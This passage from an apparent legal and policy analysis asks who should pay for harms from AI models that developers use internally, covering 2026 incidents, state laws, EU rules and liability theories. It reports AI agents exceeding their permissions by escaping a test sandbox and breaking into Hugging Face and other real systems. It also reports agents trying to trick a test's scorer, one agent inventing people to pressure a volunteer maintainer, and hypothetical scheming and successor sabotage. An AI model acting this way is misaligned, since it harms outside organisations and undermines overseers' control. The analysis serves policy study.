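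OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but Australian taxpayers still paid for a taskforce, a government review and security analysts who worked overnight. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" to balance the commercial pressure to develop AI quickly.

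RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, may have waited even longer to learn who had attacked it. In May it suspended new registrations while its security team dealt with hundreds of malicious packages. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that outside researchers blamed OpenAI's agents in September and that OpenAI began to investigate. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the evidence convincing, mainly because the packages used tricks similar to those of agents OpenAI had already admitted were its own. The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems. If the researchers are right about the source, RubyGems went four months without knowing whom it could ask to pay.

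As in DuPont's case, victims who cannot trace the harm are unlikely to sue, and nobody knows how many there are. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thinks there may be other victims nobody has heard of, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

### Tests that were already connected to the internet

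The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to scan about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, and it found four incidents in which its models had acted against real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. One model attacked a company's real website in four runs. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

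All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing contractor Irregular, describes a scenario in which models had to steal data from an invented company. Irregular's engineers did not realise that the name they had chosen matched a real internet address. Some models found the real site, took passwords and got into a database. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps to explain why nobody noticed. But a contractor that runs thousands of simulations for each model can still expect rare accidents. Several of Irregular's customers were involved. Claims Journal reports that a model from Meta also reached real systems because its testers had mistakenly given it access.

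The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately switched on internet access and asked for the developers' hacking filters to be turned off, to measure what a model could do with the same tools as a human attacker. In July it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

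| Who was testing | How the model reached outsiders | Known harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ExploitGym) | It escaped from a sandbox | Stolen data and code, and repairs |
| Anthropic, through a partner | Testers connected it by mistake | Break-ins; no costs published |
| Meta | Testers connected it by mistake | Access to a real company's systems; no costs published |
| AISI | AISI connected it on purpose | No lasting harm found; volunteers and GitHub spent time on it |

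These cases also disrupted the testers' work. AISI stopped related tests and had to review all 122 runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training.

### Who could have prevented the break-ins most cheaply?

OpenAI was the cheapest cost avoider in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could have fixed its security flaws, and its users could have been more careful with their passwords, but both already had reason to because of ordinary criminals. Neither knew about the test, whereas OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the test two weeks before the break-in.

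Suppose stopping the test on June 27 and fixing the sandbox would have cost OpenAI $200,000, and a break-in would have cost outsiders $13 million. Both figures are invented, and the staff on call had no such estimates. OpenAI itself later spent roughly $7 million on computing. With these numbers, stopping would have been worthwhile for OpenAI alone if the chance of a break-in was above about 3%, and for society as a whole if it was above 1%. OpenAI's own potential loss was large enough to justify stopping the test at a fairly low risk, so its decision to continue may owe as much to misjudging the danger as to ignoring outsiders.

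OpenAI also had unusually good information. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026), a software developer points to a May paper on ExploitGym that OpenAI helped write. An earlier OpenAI model had completed 210 of the tasks, but 90 of those did not count because it had exploited a different weakness from the one assigned. With the normal filters on, none of its attempts to exploit a weakness got through. Leaving those filters on in July would have defeated the purpose of the test, but using them only to alert staff would not have. OpenAI has concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

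Irregular could have prevented the accidental connections most easily, because it built the scenario and could check the network and the company's name before each run. One correction by Irregular would protect every developer that used the test. But the developers were better placed than Irregular to know how their models behaved. They also shared responsibility for the conditions of the work if they wanted results quickly, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests.

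Irregular says the real site lacked several common security practices, so its owner could perhaps have prevented the break-in at very little cost. Making the owner bear the loss might still be a mistake because, as in Calabresi and Hirschoff's $5 and $50 example, Irregular could then skip a very cheap precaution, in this case checking whether a name is already in use.

AISI could have limited internet access, as it already did in all its other tests. It admits that it once thought the risk acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI has no shareholders and no product to release, so it made this mistake without the commercial motives that usually explain why companies neglect risks to strangers. Making testers bear the consequences of a failure does little to prevent it if they do not see the danger.

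### Suing for negligence

If a victim sued OpenAI for negligence, the company's decision to continue after the June alert would be strong evidence of carelessness. OpenAI has written, with the benefit of hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". According to Voss, Weil thinks a lawsuit would not face the usual practical obstacles, because OpenAI identified itself, publicly disclosed that it had weakened its safeguards, and has plenty of money.

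OpenAI could answer that testers routinely switch off filters to measure dangerous abilities, which some commentators compare to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. This is a good reason to run the test without filters, but it does little to justify continuing after agents had started to get around the barriers.

The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Most American accident law deals with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to apply negligence to software, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A court might treat Hugging Face's repair bills as purely financial losses, which negligence law often does not cover. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test would have an even weaker claim, having lost only some time.

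### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

Breaking into Hugging Face would have been a crime if a person had done it. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets some victims sue for damages. But Voss, who is not a lawyer, argues that the law applies only when somebody intends the unauthorised access. The agents are not legal persons, and nobody at OpenAI meant them to access Hugging Face.

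Irregular's case comes closer to showing intent, because its staff told models to attack a company by name. But they thought the company was fictional, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they meant to enter a real company's computers without permission.

California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorised access. A state law in force since January also stops a defendant from arguing in a civil case that its AI acted autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents, but the plaintiff must still show that someone at OpenAI knew enough to meet the hacking law's standard. Lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, argue that staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Willful blindness means deliberately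 avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. The June alert helps this argument only a little, since it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

After the Medicare incident, the Australian government accepted a recommendation to examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such offences generally punish a company for not having proper precautions, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone intended the harm. Any fine would go to the state, so the victim would still need another way to recover its costs.

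### Treating a model like an employee

If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to do better on an internal test, OpenAI would probably have to pay, even if his managers had been careful. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Voss reports that Weil uses the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer handles people too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival.

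OpenAI's agents behaved more like the rough bouncer, since they pursued the task OpenAI had given them by means it had forbidden. But Weil does not think a victim can use this rule, because a model is neither a person nor an employee.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people and companies that use AI should be responsible for its harms, much as principals are responsible for agents who act on their behalf. They say that because AI has no intentions of its own, courts should judge it by an objective standard such as reasonable care. A court would then ask whether a careful person would have broken into Hugging Face to finish a test, and could easily answer no.

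This approach could change who pays in the other cases. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI gave it the task and internet access, so AISI would seem to be in the employer's position. A rule aimed at the development of dangerous models would more naturally make Anthropic pay.

### Treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School proposes strict liability, which would avoid the arguments about care and intent. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced models create a risk to computer systems that no amount of care can fully remove, as blasting does to people nearby. Under strict liability, the company that hosts a model and the user who runs it might each be liable for all of the harm.

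Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas Hugging Face lost data and staff time. He thinks that judges could extend it, especially if an attack on a computer system also caused physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt it themselves. The English rule from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which covers only damage to land, would be no easier to use.

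The facts that support a negligence claim also weaken the strict liability claim. OpenAI could argue, as in Judge Posner's tank car case, that reasonable care in the form of better monitoring would have prevented the harm, but that would come close to admitting negligence. The law professor Peter Salib lends Porcaro some support. He observes that the agents were actively trying to defeat the checks on them, and therefore doubts that better outside oversight would be enough.

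Strict liability could also discourage useful tests, because testers would have to pay for every accident. The public benefits when a tester learns that a model can hack, and Irregular argues that tests without any internet access can be too unrealistic to show this. Shavell and Weil's usual answer is to keep the liability and subsidise the activity. This seems more practical for tests than for a chatbot's everyday answers, because a government can identify a worthwhile test and help pay for it. According to Voss, Weil would also require developers to have insurance from the time they start using a model internally, which would help victims if a developer couldn't pay.

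### Lawsuits and compensation so far

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and is not seeking damages. Hugging Face is not involved in the case. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, and it accuses OpenAI of unfairly "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint relies partly on California's ban on blaming autonomous AI. The case may therefore show how much that ban helps when a developer did not intend the attack.

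State officials have also started to investigate. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for help instead of suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build better defences. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July. It later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, but no payment to Hugging Face had become public by early December.

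## What do laws require when a model is used only inside the company?

None of the main American or European laws on frontier AI makes a developer get permission before using a model inside the company. They require the largest developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report those risks to a government office, usually in confidence. These laws probably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although it is the most serious known case of internal use harming an outsider.

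### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass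 destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evades control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that receives the internal-use summaries and must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Large developers must also register and pay the office's running costs.

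Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds mandatory outside audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* explains that developers' frameworks must cover internal use there too, so an auditor could check whether a company follows its own internal rules. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

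| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
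| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In Illinois, incident reports also go to the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can seek fines for failing to report an incident or submit a summary. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York's new office can also act on its own, after a hearing, against a developer that does not register, gives false information when registering, or does not pay its share of the office's costs.

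New York is still setting up the office that will read these reports. The office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November it opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

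California's law has no general exemption for research. New York's law exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, but it does not exempt companies. Both laws require a developer to publish a safety report before deploying a model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

The revenue threshold can still exempt a research company by accident. A company that sold nothing could train a frontier model, use it only to build the next one, and never have to send the state a summary. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

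### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for its own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most frontier models that a developer uses for real work in the EU, because such use normally involves connecting the model to tools and building it into a larger system. They note that nobody has tested these boundaries yet.

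The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, comes close to the strong form of matching oversight to who bears the cost. It would lift a developer's duties for a model that it uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a company would still have duties for a frontier model that it uses only internally.

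The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up the development of a commercial product. A separate exemption for research and testing before a system enters service would probably not apply once staff were using the system for everyday work.

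A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Signatories have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). They must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. However, the detailed report on a model's abilities and risks is due only when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect that for a purely internal model, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework.

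### Rules based on size and rules based on who is harmed

What the three state laws require depends on computing power, revenue and the size of the possible harm, and barely on who would suffer it. California and New York do exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage, so a scandal that cut a developer's market value by $50 billion would not count. Damage to the developer's own buildings, computers and data would.

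This can produce odd results. Suppose an internal agent evades control and destroys its developer's $1.2 billion data centre. The developer would have to report a critical safety incident, although the loss is its own. If the agent instead did $900 million of damage to strangers and injured nobody, the size of the harm alone would not make the incident reportable.

A defender of these laws could argue that officials should hear about an agent that destroys its owner's data centre, because it could probably destroy someone else's too. That is a good reason to report the first accident, but it does not explain why the developer could leave the second unreported.

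### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in how these laws apply to internal use. The first is unclear scope. California and New York require a framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could let 300 engineers use a model every day and still call it an experiment. The word appears only in the rules about the framework, though. The duty to send summaries covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if that use isn't extensive.

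A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would require developers of advanced AI to give officials code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a developer that never released its model.

A second problem is that internal models can change faster than anyone assesses them. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to update its assessment before the next summary is due. The European code does require an update when a model's abilities change materially, but the company decides which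 changes are material.

A company could also start using a model internally and announce it between two quarterly summaries. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic began using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

Officials also know too little to ask the right questions. Kwon and Casper write that officials need to know about an internal model before they can demand information about it, but often only the developer could tell them it exists. New York's register identifies the companies but not their models. The summaries leave out the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to verify them.

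Employees can fill part of this gap by reporting problems. California protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed contractors from this protection. The same amendments dropped assessments of internal use from the public reports and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

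Even good information may not reach the people who could use it. California's law allows its agencies to share incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find limits on sharing puzzling, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to deal with a threat to national security.

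### What an internal-use risk report could contain

The state laws let developers decide what goes into a summary, so a developer could technically comply while including very little. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU and exceed them in several respects.

Developers' reports would cover the risk that a model does harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses or steals a model. For each risk, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity.

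| | A model that misbehaves | An employee who misuses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How well it hacks, writes software and hides its reasoning | How much more it helps with an attack than public models do |
| Motive | How it behaves when it seems that nobody is watching; past cheating | Staff vetting and past security violations |
| Opportunity | What it can reach, and who or what monitors it | How many people have access, and how closely the company logs their use |

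The developer would use this evidence to argue that its internal use is acceptably safe. It would only have to show that internal use added little to the risk from models already available to the public. It would also have to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion, admit what it did not know, and explain why it had left out any of the recommended evidence. The section on employees would go to regulators separately and in confidence, because it could help a thief if it became public.

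Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to fail first, as models become more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity last longer if somebody regularly tests the controls by attacking them. They think safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run, because a capable model with wide access could do harm if it were inclined to. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised a test.

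A developer would report on a model riskier than any it had released, whether because the model was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that made its motives harder to check. If an incident or a new ability undermined the developer's argument that the model was safe, the developer would have to update the report within 14 days. It would also report quarterly to account for the combined effect of many small changes.

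OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 would have met this description, since they used an unreleased model with the hacking filters switched off. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. If OpenAI had treated that as undermining its safety argument, an update would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had waited until agents took over an internal service on July 5, the update would have been due on July 19, six days after the attack ended.

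The proposal leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code that a model writes when a task is too hard for it. This is reasonable when the mistake affects only the company. But a model can harm outsiders without having a bad motive. In Irregular's tests, a report on the models' motives would not have revealed the accidental internet connection, but a check on what the models could reach might have.

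### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the definition of a "critical safety incident", which they describe as identical in all three state laws. Only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth requires no harm, but an incident must meet several conditions to qualify.

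| What the law requires | Reason to think the attack qualifies | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents got around the sandbox and tried to cheat on the test | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| This did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI | It was a test of dangerous abilities with the filters off |
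| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without human direction | Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were far below $1 billion |

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model makes its mistakes more dangerous. A reasonable reply is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The attack was the kind of event the law describes, but on a much smaller scale. No court has decided whether that amounts to a "materially increased" risk.

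The evidence about deception also became stronger after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. The later investigation found that the agents had mainly been looking for a way to trick the test's automatic scorer. But tricking a scorer is not obviously the same as getting around the developer's controls or monitoring, so OpenAI could still argue that the two are different.

California's law has no general exception for safety tests, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes only deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and this exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident. If a model escaped from a test and killed someone, the developer would have to report it, whatever the test was for. A test of hacking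 ability is also different from a test that tempts a model to deceive its developer, so it is uncertain whether the law covers OpenAI's incident.

Other incidents from 2026 fit the definition even less well. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. This was deceptive, but the law counts deception only when a model uses it against its developer.

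The length of the deadline would have mattered if the definition of a critical safety incident had covered the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's internal service. If OpenAI had recognised the incident that day, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on July 8, three days before the attack began. But the report would have gone to a state office, and neither law requires that office or the developer to warn possible victims.

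The report could also have been very short, since California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to ask how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. In OpenAI's case, the question about warnings would have been the most revealing, because the company had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

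They would also require reports of unexpected or alarming events before anyone is hurt. To limit the burden, companies could include most of these events in regular reports with more relaxed deadlines. An earlier version of the California bill came closer to this, because its definition of some incidents did not require actual harm until amendments added that requirement.

The European code looks better suited to this kind of incident. Kwon and Casper note that it covers "serious cybersecurity breaches", even by models that never reach the market. A model that breaks into another company fits that wording more easily than California's, although a developer might argue that the European code means only breaches of the developer's own security.

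### Why product liability mostly misses internal use

A company that fails to report an incident may still have to pay for the incident, but probably not under product liability law, which in the United States generally requires a sale or distribution. An American trial court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but that chatbot had been released to customers.

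Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The injured brother could sue the developer for negligence. Even though the model interacted with the public, he could not sue under product liability law, because the developer never sold or distributed it.

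Courts could extend the law to cover such cases, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so if courts stopped requiring a commercial sale, a hobbyist who put a free model into a small app might become liable for a defect he could not have found.

Hugging Face would face the same obstacle. One of the two models that attacked it was never for sale. OpenAI sold access to the other, but the agents ran on OpenAI's own copy, without the safeguards that customers get.

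The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. But a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, so a lawyer could argue that a model running in a developer's Paris office qualifies. The argument would be much weaker for a test on American servers.

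Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if an escaped agent destroyed their photographs, but Hugging Face would not have one, even if the model that attacked it had been on sale across Europe.

### Bills that would reach internal use

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill that the Future of Life Institute drafted for state legislatures, would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A company that used a model only internally would still count as a deployer, because the bill covers use "whether for the person's own use or for use by others". A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill defines a frontier model by the harm it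 could do without human control, so it would also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

A victim would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law, though the bill gives courts some added guidance. The bill does not expressly abolish the requirement of a sale, so a developer might argue that a sale is still required. The bill also mostly keeps the existing rules on compensation, which in many states would not cover purely financial losses such as Hugging Face's repair bills. It could even encourage risky tests, because one factor a court would consider is whether the developer had tested its controls in realistic conditions and not only in a sandbox.

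Congress is considering broader measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature | Effect on purely internal use |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on which models the regulator examines |
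| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | The approval rule alone would come too late |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Reaches it directly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making oversight and liability depend on who is harmed. Its liability rule would apply when a model does something its developer did not intend and a third party suffers, which describes the attack on Hugging Face well. The rule would not cover a ruined experiment inside the company. The draft also relies on evaluators, who would be there before anyone was hurt. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

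### Evaluators who already work inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

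OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes its own findings but works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Scope can matter a great deal, as it did when OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week.

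Evaluators with this kind of access can compare a company's reports with its internal evidence, which no state office can do yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also relies on Anthropic to grant it access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to theirs.

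## How well does the idea fit internal research use?

Whether research is internal is a poor guide to how much oversight a developer needs, because some internal research can hurt only the developer and some could hurt millions of strangers. An agent that ruins an experiment wastes its owner's computing time, but another agent working on the same servers for the same team might put a flaw into a model that the public will use next year. The table sorts internal failures by who bears the loss.

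| Failure | Who pays at first | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Could victims trace the loss and collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing, or a wrong result that staff catch | The developer | The developer | There are no outside victims |
| Agents break into outside systems | The owners of those systems | The developer, or whoever runs the test | Sometimes, though the law is unsettled |
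| A thief steals the model's weights | The developer and anyone the thief attacks | The developer and its data centre | Rarely |
| Staff or agents misuse customers' data | Customers and the people they mention | The developer | Only if the misuse comes to light |
| A hidden flaw passes into a released model | Users and strangers | The developer, during training | Partly |
| AI progress speeds up | Anyone who needed more time to prepare | Developers acting together, or a government | No |

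### From wasted computing to stolen weights

If an agent mistypes one setting and a training run wastes $3 million of computing before an engineer notices, the developer pays. The developer could also have easily checked the setting and can find out exactly what happened, so the strong form of matching oversight to who bears the cost works well here.

The idea works less well if nobody notices the mistake. Suppose an agent analyses a safety test and reports that a monitoring tool stops 99% of attacks, when it stops only 70%. If a colleague repeats the analysis, the company loses an afternoon's work. If nobody does, the company will rely on a tool that misses 30 attacks in every 100 instead of one, and the missed attacks may harm outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's primer on internal use, covers only highly advanced models because small, specialised ones are less likely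 to do severe harm. But it mentions models that monitor other models as a possible exception. A monitor may only read transcripts and raise alarms, but the containment of a much more capable model can depend on it.

Agents that break into outside systems, as several did in 2026, harm people who had no part in the work. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, describe how such a failure might begin inside the company. A future model could run unauthorised copies of itself on the developer's servers. The developer would have lost only some computing time, so a company that considered only its own losses might not hurry to investigate. If the model then copied itself to machines outside the company, the developer could no longer stop it by switching off its own.

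Acharya and Delaney also argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to keep governments and other skilled attackers from stealing internal models. Companies use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and these models may be far ahead of public ones in hacking and biotechnology. A developer has its own reasons to guard them, but those reasons can weaken while the danger to others stays the same. Suppose a theft six months before release would cost the developer $500 million in lost advantage over rivals, and one a week before release would cost it $50 million. The thief gets the same model without safeguards in both cases and can do roughly the same harm with it.

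Misuse of customers' data can harm outsiders even if no model reaches the internet. An engineer might let an agent read a million customer conversations to find out why a model gives bad answers, and the agent might copy some of them into a training set. Someone's medical history could then appear in a later model's answers, or 300 employees could see it without any need to. The developer could prevent this at little expense by removing names or keeping conversations off research machines. A customer such as a bank can write limits into its contract and demand an audit, but if someone asked the model about her brother's illness, the brother has no contract and will probably never find out that his information was misused.

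### Flaws that pass into the next model

Developers use agents to write training code, choose training data and grade a new model's answers. Suppose an agent writes a grading program that gives slightly more credit to answers that sound confident. The new model learns to sound sure of itself, passes its tests and goes on sale. Eight months later it assures a nurse that a wrong dose is right, an error caused by an agent that never dealt with anyone outside the company.

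*AI Behind Closed Doors* is more concerned with scheming models, which hide their real goals, than with honest mistakes. A developer might unknowingly use a scheming model to automate its research, which would give the model resources and influence over its successors. The developer might even use one to replace the safety researchers whose job is to find such models. Acharya and Delaney call the deliberate corruption of later models "successor sabotage".

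Only the developer could easily prevent either kind of flaw, since nobody else sees the training code. A patient who received the wrong dose might not have to trace the error back to the agent, because the model that advised the nurse was on the market. Product liability law, which mostly doesn't cover internal use, might therefore apply. Many victims would still go uncompensated, because a flaw that makes a model slightly overconfident produces thousands of scattered errors that look like ordinary bad luck.

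### When the harm comes from success

Faster progress can hurt outsiders even if every model does exactly what its developer wants. If models help a developer build a much better hacking model in three months instead of six, a hospital that needed six months to secure its network has only three. The developer bears no loss and gets a better product sooner, so if it protects its own interests, as the usual argument assumes, it has a reason to go faster.

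*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a "winner takes all" dynamic. The company with the best models can automate more of its research and pull further ahead of its competitors, and it may then release fewer models to keep its advantage. The primer warns that very rapid improvement inside one company could let it accumulate power that nobody outside can see or restrain, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

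Liability could do little about this. The hospital might sue whoever broke into its network, but it could hardly sue a developer for inventing something three months early. A single developer also cannot give the hospital much more time by slowing down, because its rivals would continue. And faster research may benefit outsiders overall. It might produce a cancer drug three months sooner, and the developer would collect only part of that benefit.

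### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

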